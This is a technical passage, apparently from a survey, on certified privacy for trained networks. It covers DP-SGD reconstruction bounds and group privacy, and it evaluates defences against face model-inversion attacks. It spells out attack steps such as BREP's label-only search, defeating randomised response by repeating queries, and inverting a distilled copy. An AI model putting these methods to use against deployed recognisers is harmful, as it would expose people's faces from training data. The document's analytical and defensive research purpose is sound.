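DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which never satisfies the definition with $\delta=0$. Some very unlikely outcomes are more probable with photo 17 in the training set than without it, by a factor that has no upper limit, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers all of them.

Suppose the firm trains for 100 steps, uses every photo in every step, and sets the noise level to $\sigma=10$. This training satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon\approx4.38$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. With $\kappa=0.01$, these values give a limit of 80%.

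Balle and colleagues get a better limit from Rényi differential privacy, which restricts an average of the probability ratio instead of its largest value. For a chosen $\alpha>1$ and all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, it requires

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim M(D')}\left[\left(\frac{\Pr[M(D)=\theta]}{\Pr[M(D')=\theta]}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to rare outcomes with huge ratios. The resulting limit on reconstruction is

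$$\gamma=\big(\kappa e^{\varepsilon}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

which approaches $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ as $\alpha$ grows. Gaussian noise satisfies the condition for every $\alpha$, each with its own $\varepsilon$, so the prover can pick the best one. For $T$ steps that use every photo, this gives

$$\gamma=\exp\!\left(-\Big(\sqrt{\log(1/\kappa)}-\sqrt{T/(2\sigma^2)}\Big)^2\right)$$

as long as the first square root is the larger one. In the example, the limit falls from 80% to 12.6%.

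Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, skip these definitions and work directly with the noise. An attack that ignores the model succeeds with probability at most $\kappa$, so they look for the event that has probability $\kappa$ without photo 17 and becomes as likely as possible with it. This is the worst-case argument behind randomised smoothing, applied to training. In the worst case, the photo's clipped gradient has its full length at every step, and the attacker sees $T$ noisy numbers centred on 1 instead of 0. When every step uses every photo, the limit is

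$$\gamma=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}\right)$$

The table applies all three calculations to the same training run.

| Baseline $\kappa$ | Limit from $\varepsilon=4.38$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ | Rényi limit | Limit from the noise itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Above 100% | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0090% | 0.0116% | 0.0087% |

The single pair does well in the last row and badly in the others because a value of $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ describes very rare outcomes. It is a poor guide to the success of an attacker who already has a fair chance of guessing correctly.

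If each step uses a random batch, the worst event has no simple formula, so Hayes and colleagues estimate its probability by simulation. They draw many lists of $T$ numbers from the noise alone, keep the share $\kappa$ of lists that photo 17 would make most likely, and add up how likely it would make them. With a million draws, they can limit one of the two sources of error to 0.002 and the other to 0.01, each with probability 0.999. The result is therefore a certificate with a small chance of being false, like one from smoothing. But if the baseline $\kappa$ is one in a million, they would keep only one of the million draws, and the estimate would be useless.

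#### An attack that nearly reaches the limit

Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to test how close an attacker can get to the limit. Their attacker has a list of candidates for the missing photo and sees the noisy gradient from every training step. The attack subtracts the gradients of all the known photos, which leaves the missing photo's clipped gradient plus noise. It then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, takes the inner product of that gradient with what is left, and adds up the results over all steps. The correct candidate tends to get the highest total, because its gradient matches and the noise partly cancels out.

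They tested this on a network pretrained on ImageNet, using DP-SGD to retrain its last layer on CIFAR-10. With ten candidates, the attack's success rate was very close to the limit at $\varepsilon=1$, 10 and 100. The formula above gives limits of about 16%, 76% and nearly 100%, compared with a baseline of 10%. The networks' accuracies were 61.9%, 89.1% and 91.3%, compared with 93.9% for the best network without privacy. The Rényi limit was trivial at $\varepsilon=10$ and 100. In further tests on MNIST, the attack stayed fairly close to the limit for $\varepsilon$ below 10 and up to 1,024 candidates, and the gap widened beyond that.

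The theorem's bound can't be made much tighter for a well-informed attacker. This is rare in privacy research, where attacks usually achieve much less than the proven limit.

#### Equal ε, different risk

Hayes and colleagues then changed the batch size, adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee at $\varepsilon=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ over 100 training steps. With 1% of the photos in each batch, the limit on reconstruction was about 20% and the attack reached 15%. With 99% in each batch, the limit was about 35% and the attack reached 32%.

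Part of the reason is that, with batches of 1%, photo 17 has a 37% chance of not being used in any of the 100 steps, in which case the weights can't reveal it. When it is used, less noise hides it. The two effects balance at the rare outcomes that determine $\varepsilon$, but not at the typical outcomes that determine how often an attack works. So a developer who reports only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ hasn't given enough information to determine the reconstruction risk.

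### One formula for several kinds of attack

Kulynych and colleagues generalise this approach to any private procedure. They use the trade-off curve behind the backdoor certificates, here for a tester who must decide whether the training set included photo 17. If $f(a)$ is the guaranteed minimum rate of misses at a false-alarm rate of $a$, they prove that every reconstruction attack satisfies

$$\gamma\le1-f(\kappa)$$

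The same inequality applies to an attacker who tries to infer one attribute, such as hair colour, and to one who tries to single out a record. For the Gaussian example, it gives the limits in the table's last column. Privacy accountants can compute the curve for DP-SGD with random batches, so the prover doesn't need the simulation that Hayes and colleagues use. Kulynych and colleagues conjecture that no better inequality holds in general.

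A second version of the bound doesn't require the baseline $\kappa$, which helps with faces because nobody can calculate $\kappa$ for an attacker with a face generator. The attacker's advantage $\gamma-\kappa$ is at most the value of $\delta$ at $\varepsilon=0$, whatever the baseline. In the example, this bound is 38 percentage points, and the worst case is an attacker whose chance of success rises from 31% to 69%. Lowering the bound to 5 points would take about eight times as much noise.

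The better proofs let developers use less noise. Kulynych and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and required that no attacker gain more than 15 points. Under the Rényi analysis, this took so much noise that the model was right only 52% of the time. Under their own analysis, it took about 20% less noise, and the model was right 70% of the time. The second model may well leak more than the first, but it still provably meets the requirement.

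They also analysed the 2020 US census, whose state-level figures satisfy differential privacy with $\varepsilon=10.6$ at $\delta=10^{-10}$. Under a standard calculation, an attacker trying to infer an attribute could gain more than 99 percentage points of accuracy. The limit is 73 points under the Rényi calculation and 52 under theirs. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they report a gain of less than 0.001 points. That last number is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no" is already right 99.99% of the time. Even a perfect attack, which would expose every patient, could gain only 0.01 points.

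Kulynych and colleagues warn that a baseline set too low can make a release look safer than it is.

### Very large ε against realistic attackers

Many developers use values of $\varepsilon$ at which the worst-case limits are weak, and defend this choice by pointing out that attacks still fail. Kulynych and colleagues cite work by Ziller and colleagues (2024) on medical images as evidence that even an $\varepsilon$ above 10 prevents practical reconstruction.

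Other experiments gave similar results. Balle and colleagues trained private classifiers on MNIST and attacked them with a network that turns weights into images. Even a large $\varepsilon$ stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. With strong privacy, the attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the missing image. Hayes and colleagues tried a stronger attack, which uses every noisy gradient but no prior information about the image except its size and the range of its pixel values. It began to work at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

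These measurements are of particular attacks, and they depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Hayes and colleagues found that at $\varepsilon=10$, an attacker with ten candidates for a CIFAR-10 image picks the right one about three times in four.

At large $\varepsilon$, the limit that the theorems prove depends on the attacker's baseline. It can stay small if the baseline is tiny, as it does for an attacker who knows only the range of the pixel values. No theorem shows that the attackers a firm will face have such a small baseline. An attacker who knows that photo 17 is one of 200 pictures on employee 12's social media page has a baseline of at least 1 in 200.

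A second gap is that the limits for DP-SGD assume the attacker sees every intermediate gradient, while someone who steals a phone with the model on it gets only the final weights. Hayes and colleagues found that attacks on the final weights did far worse, and in some special cases of DP-SGD the final weights provably leak less. For ordinary neural networks, the certificate still has to assume access to every intermediate gradient.

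### Thirty photos of the same person

When Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD, they cited the 2015 attack that recovered faces and wrote that their method protects against a stronger adversary, who has the model's parameters. The method does protect photo 17 against this adversary, but the guarantee is much weaker for a likeness of employee 12 that draws on all thirty photos.

By group privacy, the limit for a set of $k$ photos is $\kappa e^{k\varepsilon}$. With thirty photos per person and $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is $e^{30}$, or about 11 trillion, so the limit is below 1 only if the attacker's baseline is below about one in 11 trillion. The more exact calculation for the Gaussian noise example has the same problem, because $k$ photos can shift each noisy sum by $k$ clipping lengths, which changes $\sqrt T/\sigma$ to $k\sqrt T/\sigma$. Keeping the 9.2% limit for thirty photos would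 take thirty times as much noise.

This is the worst case, in which all the photos push the weights in the same direction. But photos of one person with one label probably do push in similar directions, since that is how the network learns the face.

#### Attacks on privately trained networks

In early tests, private training did little against inversion. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with DP-SGD at values of $\varepsilon$ down to 0.1, then attacked them. They used MNIST because they had trouble training useful private face recognisers. The attack still recovered the digits, and sometimes did better at $\varepsilon=0.1$ than at $\varepsilon=1$. They suggest that limiting what a network learns from each image may push it towards the general features of a class, which the attacker wants.

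Their baseline was images made from public data alone. On MNIST that baseline is easy to beat, because the public set contained only the digits 0 to 4 and the private set only 5 to 9. The result also doesn't conflict with any theorem. The general shape of a 7 isn't private information about anyone, and each private digit had about 6,000 training images, so even at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the factor that bounds the effect of a whole class is around $e^{600}$.

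Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, attacked a differentially private MNIST classifier ($\varepsilon=2.9$, 89% accuracy) without access to its weights. Their method trains a copy of the target from its answers and, at the same time, a generator whose images the copy assigns to the chosen digit. Volunteers tried to name the digits in the reconstructions, and Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that privacy had not prevented the attack. The survey had only 13 participants, who had correctly named 49% of the digits reconstructed from the same kind of network without privacy protection. Aïvodji and colleagues say that protecting a whole class would require a form of group privacy, which would make the classifier less useful.

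*Robust Privacy* (2026) ran a label-only attack against a face recognition network. The attack succeeded 73% of the time without a defence and 17% of the time with DP-SGD, but DP-SGD also reduced the network's accuracy to 61.7%.

No proof accounts for the drop from 73% to 17%. The test used noise levels between 0.01 and 0.05, whereas Abadi and colleagues' example used 4. At a noise level of 0.05, a single step that certainly includes a photo already has an $\varepsilon$ of about 280 at $\delta=10^{-5}$, and the guarantee for all of a person's photos is weaker still. At these settings, DP-SGD is an empirical defence with considerable drawbacks. *Human-Unrecognizable Differential Private Noised Image Generation Method* also describes an attack by An and colleagues, based on the face generator StyleGAN, as getting past DP-SGD even with strong privacy settings.

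### Protecting a whole person

The obvious remedy is to protect more than one record at a time. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed extending differential privacy to do this in *Broadening Differential Privacy for Deep Learning Against Model Inversion Attacks*, and Yang and colleagues describe versions that protect a class or a subclass.

For the firm, this means counting each employee's whole set of photos as one record. The limit $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ then applies to any likeness an attacker could derive from the set, where $\kappa$ is the chance that the best portrait made from public knowledge would pass as employee 12.

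Unfortunately, the same inequality also limits how well the camera can recognise employee 12. Suppose there are $C$ possible names, and that a name means nothing without that person's photos. A program that trains without them would then match the face to the right name with probability $1/C$. Adding the photos can raise that probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

$$\Pr[\text{the camera names employee 12 correctly}]\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{C}$$

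With 1,000 names and $\varepsilon=1$, the camera is right at most 0.27% of the time. For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log 900\approx6.8$. Training on public faces first doesn't remove this limit, because it can teach the network to tell people apart but not which of them is employee 12. The assumption does exclude one trick, in which the program gives every unfamiliar face the one name that has no photos.

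The limit applies only to models that recognise individuals. A pneumonia classifier can learn what the label means from other patients, so removing one patient need not reduce its accuracy on that patient, and the loss of accuracy at $\varepsilon=1$ may be acceptable.

#### What remains at 90% accuracy

At $\varepsilon=6.8$, the attacker's chance of success is at most 900 times the baseline. DP-SGD can't reach this $\varepsilon$ because it adds Gaussian noise. If every step uses every photo, 90% accuracy requires $\sqrt T/\sigma$ to be at least 4.37, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 27 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. The table shows the limits on reconstruction when the camera is 90% accurate and the noise is as strong as that accuracy allows.

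| Attacker's baseline $\kappa$ | Limit with $\varepsilon=6.8$, $\delta=0$ | Limit with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 35% |

In the first row, the attacker might have a staff directory with 1,000 portraits and no names. Neither kind of training can certify much against this attacker, because a camera that recognises 90% of employees will match the portraits to names.

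The values in the middle column cannot be any lower. Suppose the attacker with a million public faces uses a camera that spreads strangers evenly over its 1,000 names. The camera labels about 1,000 of the faces as employee 12, and the right face is among them 90% of the time. A random pick from these succeeds 0.09% of the time, which is exactly the limit. A certificate at this level would allow only what correct recognition reveals.

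A camera that rejects strangers needs a larger $\varepsilon$. If it always recognises employee 12 and accepts only one stranger in 10,000, it multiplies the attacker's odds by 10,000, so its $\varepsilon$ must be at least 9.2.

These figures are limits that a private camera can't beat, and building one with 90% accuracy at $\varepsilon=6.8$ may not be possible. Training would have to hide each person's entire contribution while learning a new face from thirty photos, and Zhang and colleagues struggled to train a useful face recogniser even when they protected only individual photos.

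The limits are weaker for generating a portrait than for picking from a list, because many people resemble each other. If a generic face would pass for one in every 500 employees, $\kappa$ is 0.002. Multiplying that by 900 gives 1.8, and since no probability can exceed 1, this limit rules nothing out.

### From robustness to privacy

Differential privacy provides both resistance to reconstruction and certificates against poisoned training data. Conversely, some theorems derive privacy from another kind of protection.

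Balle and colleagues prove one for reconstruction. Suppose the attacker has narrowed photo 17 down to two candidates, $z$ and $z'$, and gives them probabilities $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. If no such attacker identifies the photo with probability above $\gamma$, for any pair of candidates and any other training records, the training program satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy with

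$$\delta=\max\{0,\;(e^{\varepsilon}+1)\gamma-e^{\varepsilon}\}$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker's better guess is right 73.1% of the time before seeing the weights. If seeing the weights never raises this success rate, $\delta$ is zero. If it raises the rate to 75%, $\delta$ is 0.07. So a certificate that holds against attackers this well informed amounts to differential privacy, and one that is easier to achieve has to assume that the attacker knows less.

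Other theorems start from robustness to poisoning. In 2023, Hopkins and colleagues, and separately Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, published general ways to turn a robust statistical estimator into a private one. To see the basic idea, suppose the firm wants to publish the median age of its 1,000 employees, whose ages are all whole numbers from 18 to 80.

1. For each possible answer $t$, the program computes a score $s(t)$, the smallest number of employees whose ages would have to change to make $t$ the median.
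2. It picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon s(t)/2}$.

Changing one employee's age changes every score by at most 1. The weights and their total therefore each change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This makes the procedure private whether or not the median is robust.

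Robustness makes the private answer accurate. The true median has score 0 and weight 1. At $\varepsilon=1$, each answer that would need 18 or more changed ages to become the median has a weight of at most $e^{-9}$, so together these answers have less than a 1% chance of being picked. If 18 false ages out of 1,000 can hardly move the median, the private answer will very likely be close to the true one.

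These results concern statistical estimation, such as finding a population's mean or covariance, and the construction isn't practical for the firm's network. The program would have to score every possible network by the smallest number of photos that would need to change for training to produce it, which nobody can compute. There are also too many possible networks. Even with only a million one-byte weights, the calculation used for the median would require a training method that stays stable when more than 11 million photos change, and the firm has 30,000.

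These theorems also require an estimator that barely changes when someone alters its training records. A certified radius covers only changes to the queries sent to a network whose weights are already fixed, so the theorems can't convert that radius into privacy for the training set.

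## Can randomised smoothing of queries certify resistance to inversion?

A certified radius can't be converted into privacy for the training set, but it might still hide something about a query. *Robust Privacy*, a paper that Jin and colleagues posted in January 2026 and later revised, starts from this idea. If the door camera provably gives the same name to every photo within a distance $R$ of $x$, someone who sees only the name can't tell $x$ from any of those neighbours. Jin and colleagues say that $x$ has $R$-Robust Privacy under a classifier $f$ if

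$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|\le R$$

This is the condition for a certified radius, reinterpreted. Bound propagation could prove it, but Jin and colleagues use randomised smoothing, so the radius has a small chance $\alpha$ of being wrong.

### What one released label reveals

Their main theorem limits how well an observer can tell two neighbouring queries apart. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the camera receives $x$ or a neighbour $x'$ within distance $R$. The observer knows both photos, sees the released name, and guesses which photo it was. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ the radius is valid, so both photos give the same name and the guess is right half the time. In the remaining cases, the proof assumes the observer is always right. Therefore

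$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\le\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha=\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The observer's advantage over a coin toss is at most $\alpha/2$, or half a percentage point at $\alpha=0.01$.

A second theorem applies this to a single attribute. Suppose the query is a medical record, and the observer knows everything in it except the person's age. Changing only the age by $t$ moves the record by a distance of $t$, so the observer's advantage in distinguishing the true age from any other age within $R$ of it is again at most $\alpha/2$.

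The bound holds for the exact majority vote, but a real system releases the winner of a finite sample. At the edge of the certified radius the vote may be almost tied, so the sampled winner can differ from the exact one. If $x$ always gives "employee 12" and $x'$ gives it only half the time, an observer guessing between $x$ and $x'$ is right 75% of the time, far above the theorem's 50.5% limit for exact votes.

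The definition is also easy to satisfy, because every deterministic classifier meets it with a radius equal to the distance from $x$ to the nearest decision boundary. If a model reports only whether someone is over 50, adding symmetric noise to the age protects the age only if the noise moves the cutoff. The cutoff stays the same because a 51-year-old still gets more votes for "over 50" than against, so the smoothed model's answer reveals exactly as much as before.

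### Hiding a person's age

Jin and colleagues measured how smoothing affects the inference of age. Their attacker knows the other attributes, sees the label, and works out which ages are compatible with it. For the median person, the unprotected model left an interval of 23.50 years. Smoothing with 5,000 samples per query and $\sigma=0.6$ widened it to 27.73 years, with 92.86% accuracy. At $\sigma=1$, the interval was 29.96 years and the accuracy 84.21%.

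So the attacker's uncertainty grew by about six and a half years, and the model failed to give the right answer for roughly one person in six. With 1,000 samples at $\sigma=1$, the interval was 28.37 years and the accuracy was 81.95%. Jin and colleagues present this as evidence that more computation can improve both privacy and accuracy. But the exact vote doesn't depend on the number of samples, so the extra 1.6 years come from estimating that vote more accurately.

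The January version of the paper used body mass index instead, with a model that recommended insulin to anyone above 33.4. At $\sigma=3$, the smoothed model was right for 89.04% of people and abstained for the other 10.96%. It abstains when a person's index is close to the cutoff, so anyone who sees an abstention learns the index more precisely than they would from either recommendation.

### Inverting a smoothed face recogniser

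The second experiment is about model inversion. Jin and colleagues attacked a smoothed network, FaceNet64, that recognises 1,000 people from CelebA. They used BREP, a label-only attack that Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. It assumes that a face deep inside the region labelled "employee 12" looks more like employee 12 than one near the boundary does, and it searches for the deepest point:

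1. The attacker generates random faces until the network labels one as employee 12. This first face is rarely a good likeness.
2. Around its latent vector $z$, the attacker picks 32 random points on a sphere and asks the network to name the face at each.
3. If some points give other names, the attacker moves $z$ away from them.
4. If all 32 points give "employee 12", the attacker makes the sphere 1.3 times larger and continues.

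With $u_i$ for the direction of the $i$th point, $n$ for the number of points and $a$ for the step size, the move in the third step is

$$z_{\text{new}}=z-\frac{a}{n}\sum_{i:\,\text{name}_i\ne c}u_i$$

where $c$ is the targeted name. The attack stops when it can no longer find a larger sphere that lies entirely inside the region. In Kahla and colleagues' own test on an undefended FaceNet64, it reached an attack accuracy of 75.67% across 300 people. Recovering a face took between 10,000 and 16,000 queries.

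Jin and colleagues targeted 100 people and compared smoothing with two other defences, DP-SGD and randomised response. Randomised response returns the network's answer with probability $p$ and otherwise a random wrong name.

| Defence | Setting | Accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, 100 samples | $\sigma=0.03$ | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, 100 samples | $\sigma=0.05$ | 98.4% | 21% |
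| Smoothing, 100 samples | $\sigma=0.06$ | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, 100 samples | $\sigma=0.08$ | 81.6% | 8% |
| Smoothing, 10 samples | $\sigma=0.08$ | 78.3% | 12% |
| Smoothing, 100 samples | $\sigma=0.1$ | 59.4% | 4% |
| DP-SGD | noise level 0.01 | 97.3% | 44% |
| Randomised response | $p=0.95$ | 95.4% | 71% |

Against this attack, smoothing gives the best compromise. DP-SGD matched its 17% only at a much lower accuracy.

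The accuracy figures make all the defences look better than they are. In the January version, Jin and colleagues describe the test set as one photo per person, chosen because the undefended network was most confident about it. The undefended network therefore scores 100%, and the 100% at $\sigma=0.03$ doesn't mean that smoothing leaves accuracy on ordinary photos unchanged. With 100 targets, the difference between 8% and 12% is only four people, which could be chance.

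### Whose data does the certificate protect?

The theorem protects a query that the observer doesn't know, such as a visitor's photo. In model inversion, the attacker generates the query and knows every pixel of it, so making it hard to distinguish from neighbouring queries protects nobody. The private information is in the thirty training photos of employee 12 that shaped the decision boundary, and the training set doesn't appear in the definition or the theorem.

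Suppose the firm trains one camera with employee 12's photos and another without them. Both could have large certified radii around every query and still give different names to employee 12's face. If smoothing preserves the first camera's accuracy, an attacker with a million public faces could still show them all to that camera and keep those it labels as employee 12.

The inversion runs didn't produce certificates for the queries either. The system returned the most common name among 10 or 100 noisy copies without checking whether the vote was decisive. Even a unanimous vote of 100 would have proved little. At $\alpha=0.01$, it gives a lower bound of $0.01^{1/100}\approx0.955$ on the winner's true share, so the largest possible radius at $\sigma=0.1$ is

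$$0.1\times\Phi^{-1}(0.955)\approx0.17$$

With 10 samples it is about 0.03. At $\sigma=0.03$, the highest noise level in the table that kept 100% accuracy, 100 samples can certify at most 0.05.

Kahla and colleagues used 64 × 64-pixel colour photos. A change of length 0.17, spread evenly over such a photo, alters each value by about 0.4 of one brightness step. Even for a visitor's private photo, the certificate would therefore hide only which of several visually identical pictures the camera received.

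#### Why the attack may have failed

Jin and colleagues explain the fall in attack accuracy geometrically. Smoothing surrounds each query with a region where the model returns the same name, so the attacker can't tell from nearby probes which direction to search in.

The certified plateaus are too small to explain this, because two visibly different faces are much further apart than 0.17. BREP is also built to handle plateaus. When all its probes return the targeted name, it enlarges the sphere until some don't. A plateau could stop the search only if it were larger than any sphere the attack tries.

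Another possibility is that the noise changes which faces the network assigns to each name. At $\sigma=0.1$, the smoothed network misnames about 40% of the photos it was most confident about before smoothing, so for many people the region of inputs given their name no longer contains even a very clear photo of them. The attack might find the middle of that region and still produce a poor likeness. This explanation fits less well at $\sigma=0.03$, where the network named every test photo correctly and attack accuracy still fell to 44%.

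If the second explanation is right, a better smoothed classifier could leak more. A base classifier trained on noisy photos would recognise more faces through the noise, which might also help the attacker. Running the same attack on a network trained with noise would help distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Attackers the experiment leaves out

Jin and colleagues ran BREP at its recommended settings, which Kahla and colleagues had tuned by hand on networks without smoothing. An adaptive attacker could start with a larger sphere, use more probes or take different steps. Published attacks have often recovered far more after similarly small changes.

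Some attacks don't probe around a query. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) collects the target's predicted labels for public images and uses them to train a diffusion model that generates images for a given label. The attacker then uses this model to generate images for the targeted label. LOKT inverts its substitute networks instead. Both attacks need sensible names for a wide range of faces, which an accurate smoothed camera provides.

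An attacker who steals the weights can leave out the smoothing altogether, as with any defence that only changes the answers.

### How Jin and colleagues answer

Jin and colleagues address several of these points. They made the system answer every query because a system that often abstained would defeat the attack trivially by withholding feedback. That is a good reason, but answering every query makes the experiment a test of an empirical defence.

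They also report that, at $\delta=10^{-5}$, the $\varepsilon$ of their DP-SGD baseline ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million, and they write that the formal guarantee has no quantitative meaning at that size. They argue that stronger noise would have ruined the network's accuracy, and that the interface therefore needs its own defence. This is a fair comparison of what works against BREP at a given accuracy, but it doesn't show that smoothing offers a better certificate than DP-SGD, because neither network had a useful guarantee for its training data.

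They argue more broadly that DP-SGD acts in the wrong place, because it limits what the network memorises, while the attack exploits how answers change from one query to the next. They see the two methods as complementary and suggest training with DP-SGD and answering queries with the other, but leave the combination to future work. In such a system, any certificate for the training photos would come from DP-SGD.

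Jin and colleagues tested the limits of their method against model distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of a network on the network's outputs. They applied an attack called DisGUIDE to a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier. Adding more noise made both the copy and the original less accurate, and using fewer samples tended to do the same. They conclude that smoothing hides details around individual queries but leaves the network's overall behaviour open to copying, and they recommend limiting the number of queries to counter this.

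Jin and colleagues treat distillation as a separate threat from inversion, but an attacker can use distillation to carry out inversion. Someone who has copied the door camera's model has the copy's weights, so they can compute its gradients and run any white-box inversion attack on it. LOKT works in much the same way. Jin and colleagues exclude distillation from their method's scope, so they also exclude one of the strongest label-only methods for reconstructing employee 12's face.

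### Randomising the name

Randomised response did worst in the experiment, yet it is the only defence in the table with a simple guarantee that covers the training data. If the camera knows $C$ names, any answer is at most $p(C-1)/(1-p)$ times as likely under one true label as under another. One answer therefore satisfies differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p\,(C-1)}{1-p}$$

This holds however much of the training set is replaced, because even replacing all thirty photos of employee 12 can only change the network's answer from one name to another. For 1,000 names, $\varepsilon$ is 9.9 at $p=0.95$ and 7.5 at $p=0.65$, the lowest value in the experiment.

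The guarantee weakens with every query. BREP needs at least 10,000 answers to recover one face, and at $p=0.95$ the budgets for 10,000 answers add up to about 98,500.

If the system draws fresh noise for each query, the attacker can also remove the noise by repeating queries. At $p=0.65$, the chance that 32 probes all get truthful answers is about one in a million, so the standard attack would almost never enlarge its sphere. If the attacker sends each probe ten times and keeps the most common name, all 32 names are right about 98% of the time. Storing the answer to each photo would prevent this, although the attacker could try sending slightly different copies.

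### Differentially private noise on the scores

Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *One Parameter Defense*, add noise to the confidence scores and keep the predicted name. Their method takes these steps:

1. It sorts the scores and gives each one a range of its own, with borders halfway between neighbouring scores.
2. In each range it lists five evenly spaced candidates and draws one at random, favouring those close to the original score.
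3. It converts the drawn values $y'_i$ into new scores $z_i$ that add up to 1:

$$z_i=\frac{e^{\varepsilon y'_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{\varepsilon y'_j/2}}$$

For scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the two ranges meet at 0.5. If the method draws 0.4 and 0.9 at $\varepsilon=2$, it releases 0.38 and 0.62. The order of the scores never changes, so neither does the classifier's accuracy.

Ye and colleagues prove that this method is $k\varepsilon$-differentially private for $k$ classes, but the "dataset" in the proof is a single list of scores. They acknowledge that the method doesn't protect the training data, and explain that the inversion attacks they consider are designed to reconstruct whatever input produced the scores, whether or not it was in the training set.

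The proof covers very little even for those inputs. It compares a list $y$ only with lists $\hat y$ for which

$$y_i+y_{i+1}=\hat y_i+\hat y_{i+1}$$

for every pair of neighbouring scores, because otherwise the two lists would have different ranges. If the first score rises by $t$, the second must fall by $t$, the third must rise by $t$, and so on. With an odd number of classes, the total would change by $t$. Scores must add up to 1, so $t$ is zero and the list has no neighbour except itself. With an even number, such as the firm's 1,000 names, $t$ can't exceed the second-smallest score, which is usually tiny. The scores for two different photos will almost never count as neighbours.

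The second step has another gap. The random draw is private only if a candidate's preference value can change by only a limited amount. The method sets this value to one divided by the distance to the original score, so the value grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

The number of queries is also a problem. With 1,000 names and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the stated guarantee for a single answer is already $k\varepsilon=100$. Ye and colleagues add a theorem that limits how often someone may submit the same input. For ten classes, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a total budget of 2, their formula allows seven submissions, whereas adding up the budgets allows only two. The limit of seven isn't justified, because the proof uses a lemma in the wrong direction. The proof shows only that an average measure of leakage stays small, which doesn't imply differential privacy. Both limits apply only to repeats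 of one input, while an inversion attack sends thousands of different inputs.

In their experiments, the defence worked well against membership inference. On MNIST it reduced one attack's accuracy from 70.4% to 49.8%, about as good as guessing. It hardly changed the error of an inversion decoder. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the error rose from 0.392 to 0.426 on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it fell from 0.935 to 0.924, so the reconstructions got slightly closer to the originals. Ye and colleagues argue that squared error is a poor measure of what people can recognise, and they show reconstructions that look vaguer with the defence. They also tried training the decoder on the altered scores, but the training didn't converge.

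This defence doesn't affect a label-only attacker, because it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Several of the same researchers published such an attack that year. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the target's error rate to estimate how far records lie from its decision boundary, then uses those distances to generate substitute scores for training a decoder.

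### A prediction service that protects its training data

An interface can have a proper certificate for the training set. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) defines one by requiring the whole exchange of queries and answers to be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with respect to the training records. This must hold however the queries are chosen, even if each depends on earlier answers, as in BREP. Ye and colleagues cite this definition but replace the training set with the model.

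In the simplest method that Dwork and Feldman analyse, the firm splits its photos into separate groups, trains an ordinary network on each, and lets the networks vote on a query. If $n_c$ networks vote for name $c$, the service returns that name with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon n_c/2}$. Changing photo 17 affects only one network and so moves at most one vote, which makes each answer $\varepsilon$-differentially private.

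As with poisoning, the firm has too few photos for this to work well, since at most thirty networks can have been trained on a photo of employee 12. Suppose each of those networks learns every face from a single photo, and all thirty vote for employee 12. To pick the right name from 1,000 in 90% of cases, the service still needs $\varepsilon\approx0.61$ per answer. If these values are simply added, a total budget of $\varepsilon=8$ allows 13 answers, while the 10,000 queries of a BREP attack bring the total to about 6,100. Better accounting lowers that total, but not to a useful level. The guarantee also covers only one photo at a time, since replacing all thirty could change every vote.

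The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no classifiers is. It is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. According to a theoretical result in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), such a service can answer $m$ queries privately if the number of training examples is about $\sqrt m$ times the VC dimension. For 10,000 queries, about 100 times the VC dimension is enough.

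*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) removed the limit on the number of queries, but its method requires a training set that grows with the square of the VC dimension. For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least on the order of the number of weights. A network with a million weights would then need around a trillion examples for this guarantee, far more than the firm's 30,000 photos.

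## Can bounds computed through the network certify privacy?

A robustness proof can safely overestimate the range of outputs a network might produce. If bound propagation computes too wide a range, it may fail to certify a stable answer, but it never certifies an unstable one. A privacy proof, however, has to show that at least a certain set of secrets could have produced what the attacker saw, so overestimating that set would overstate the protection.

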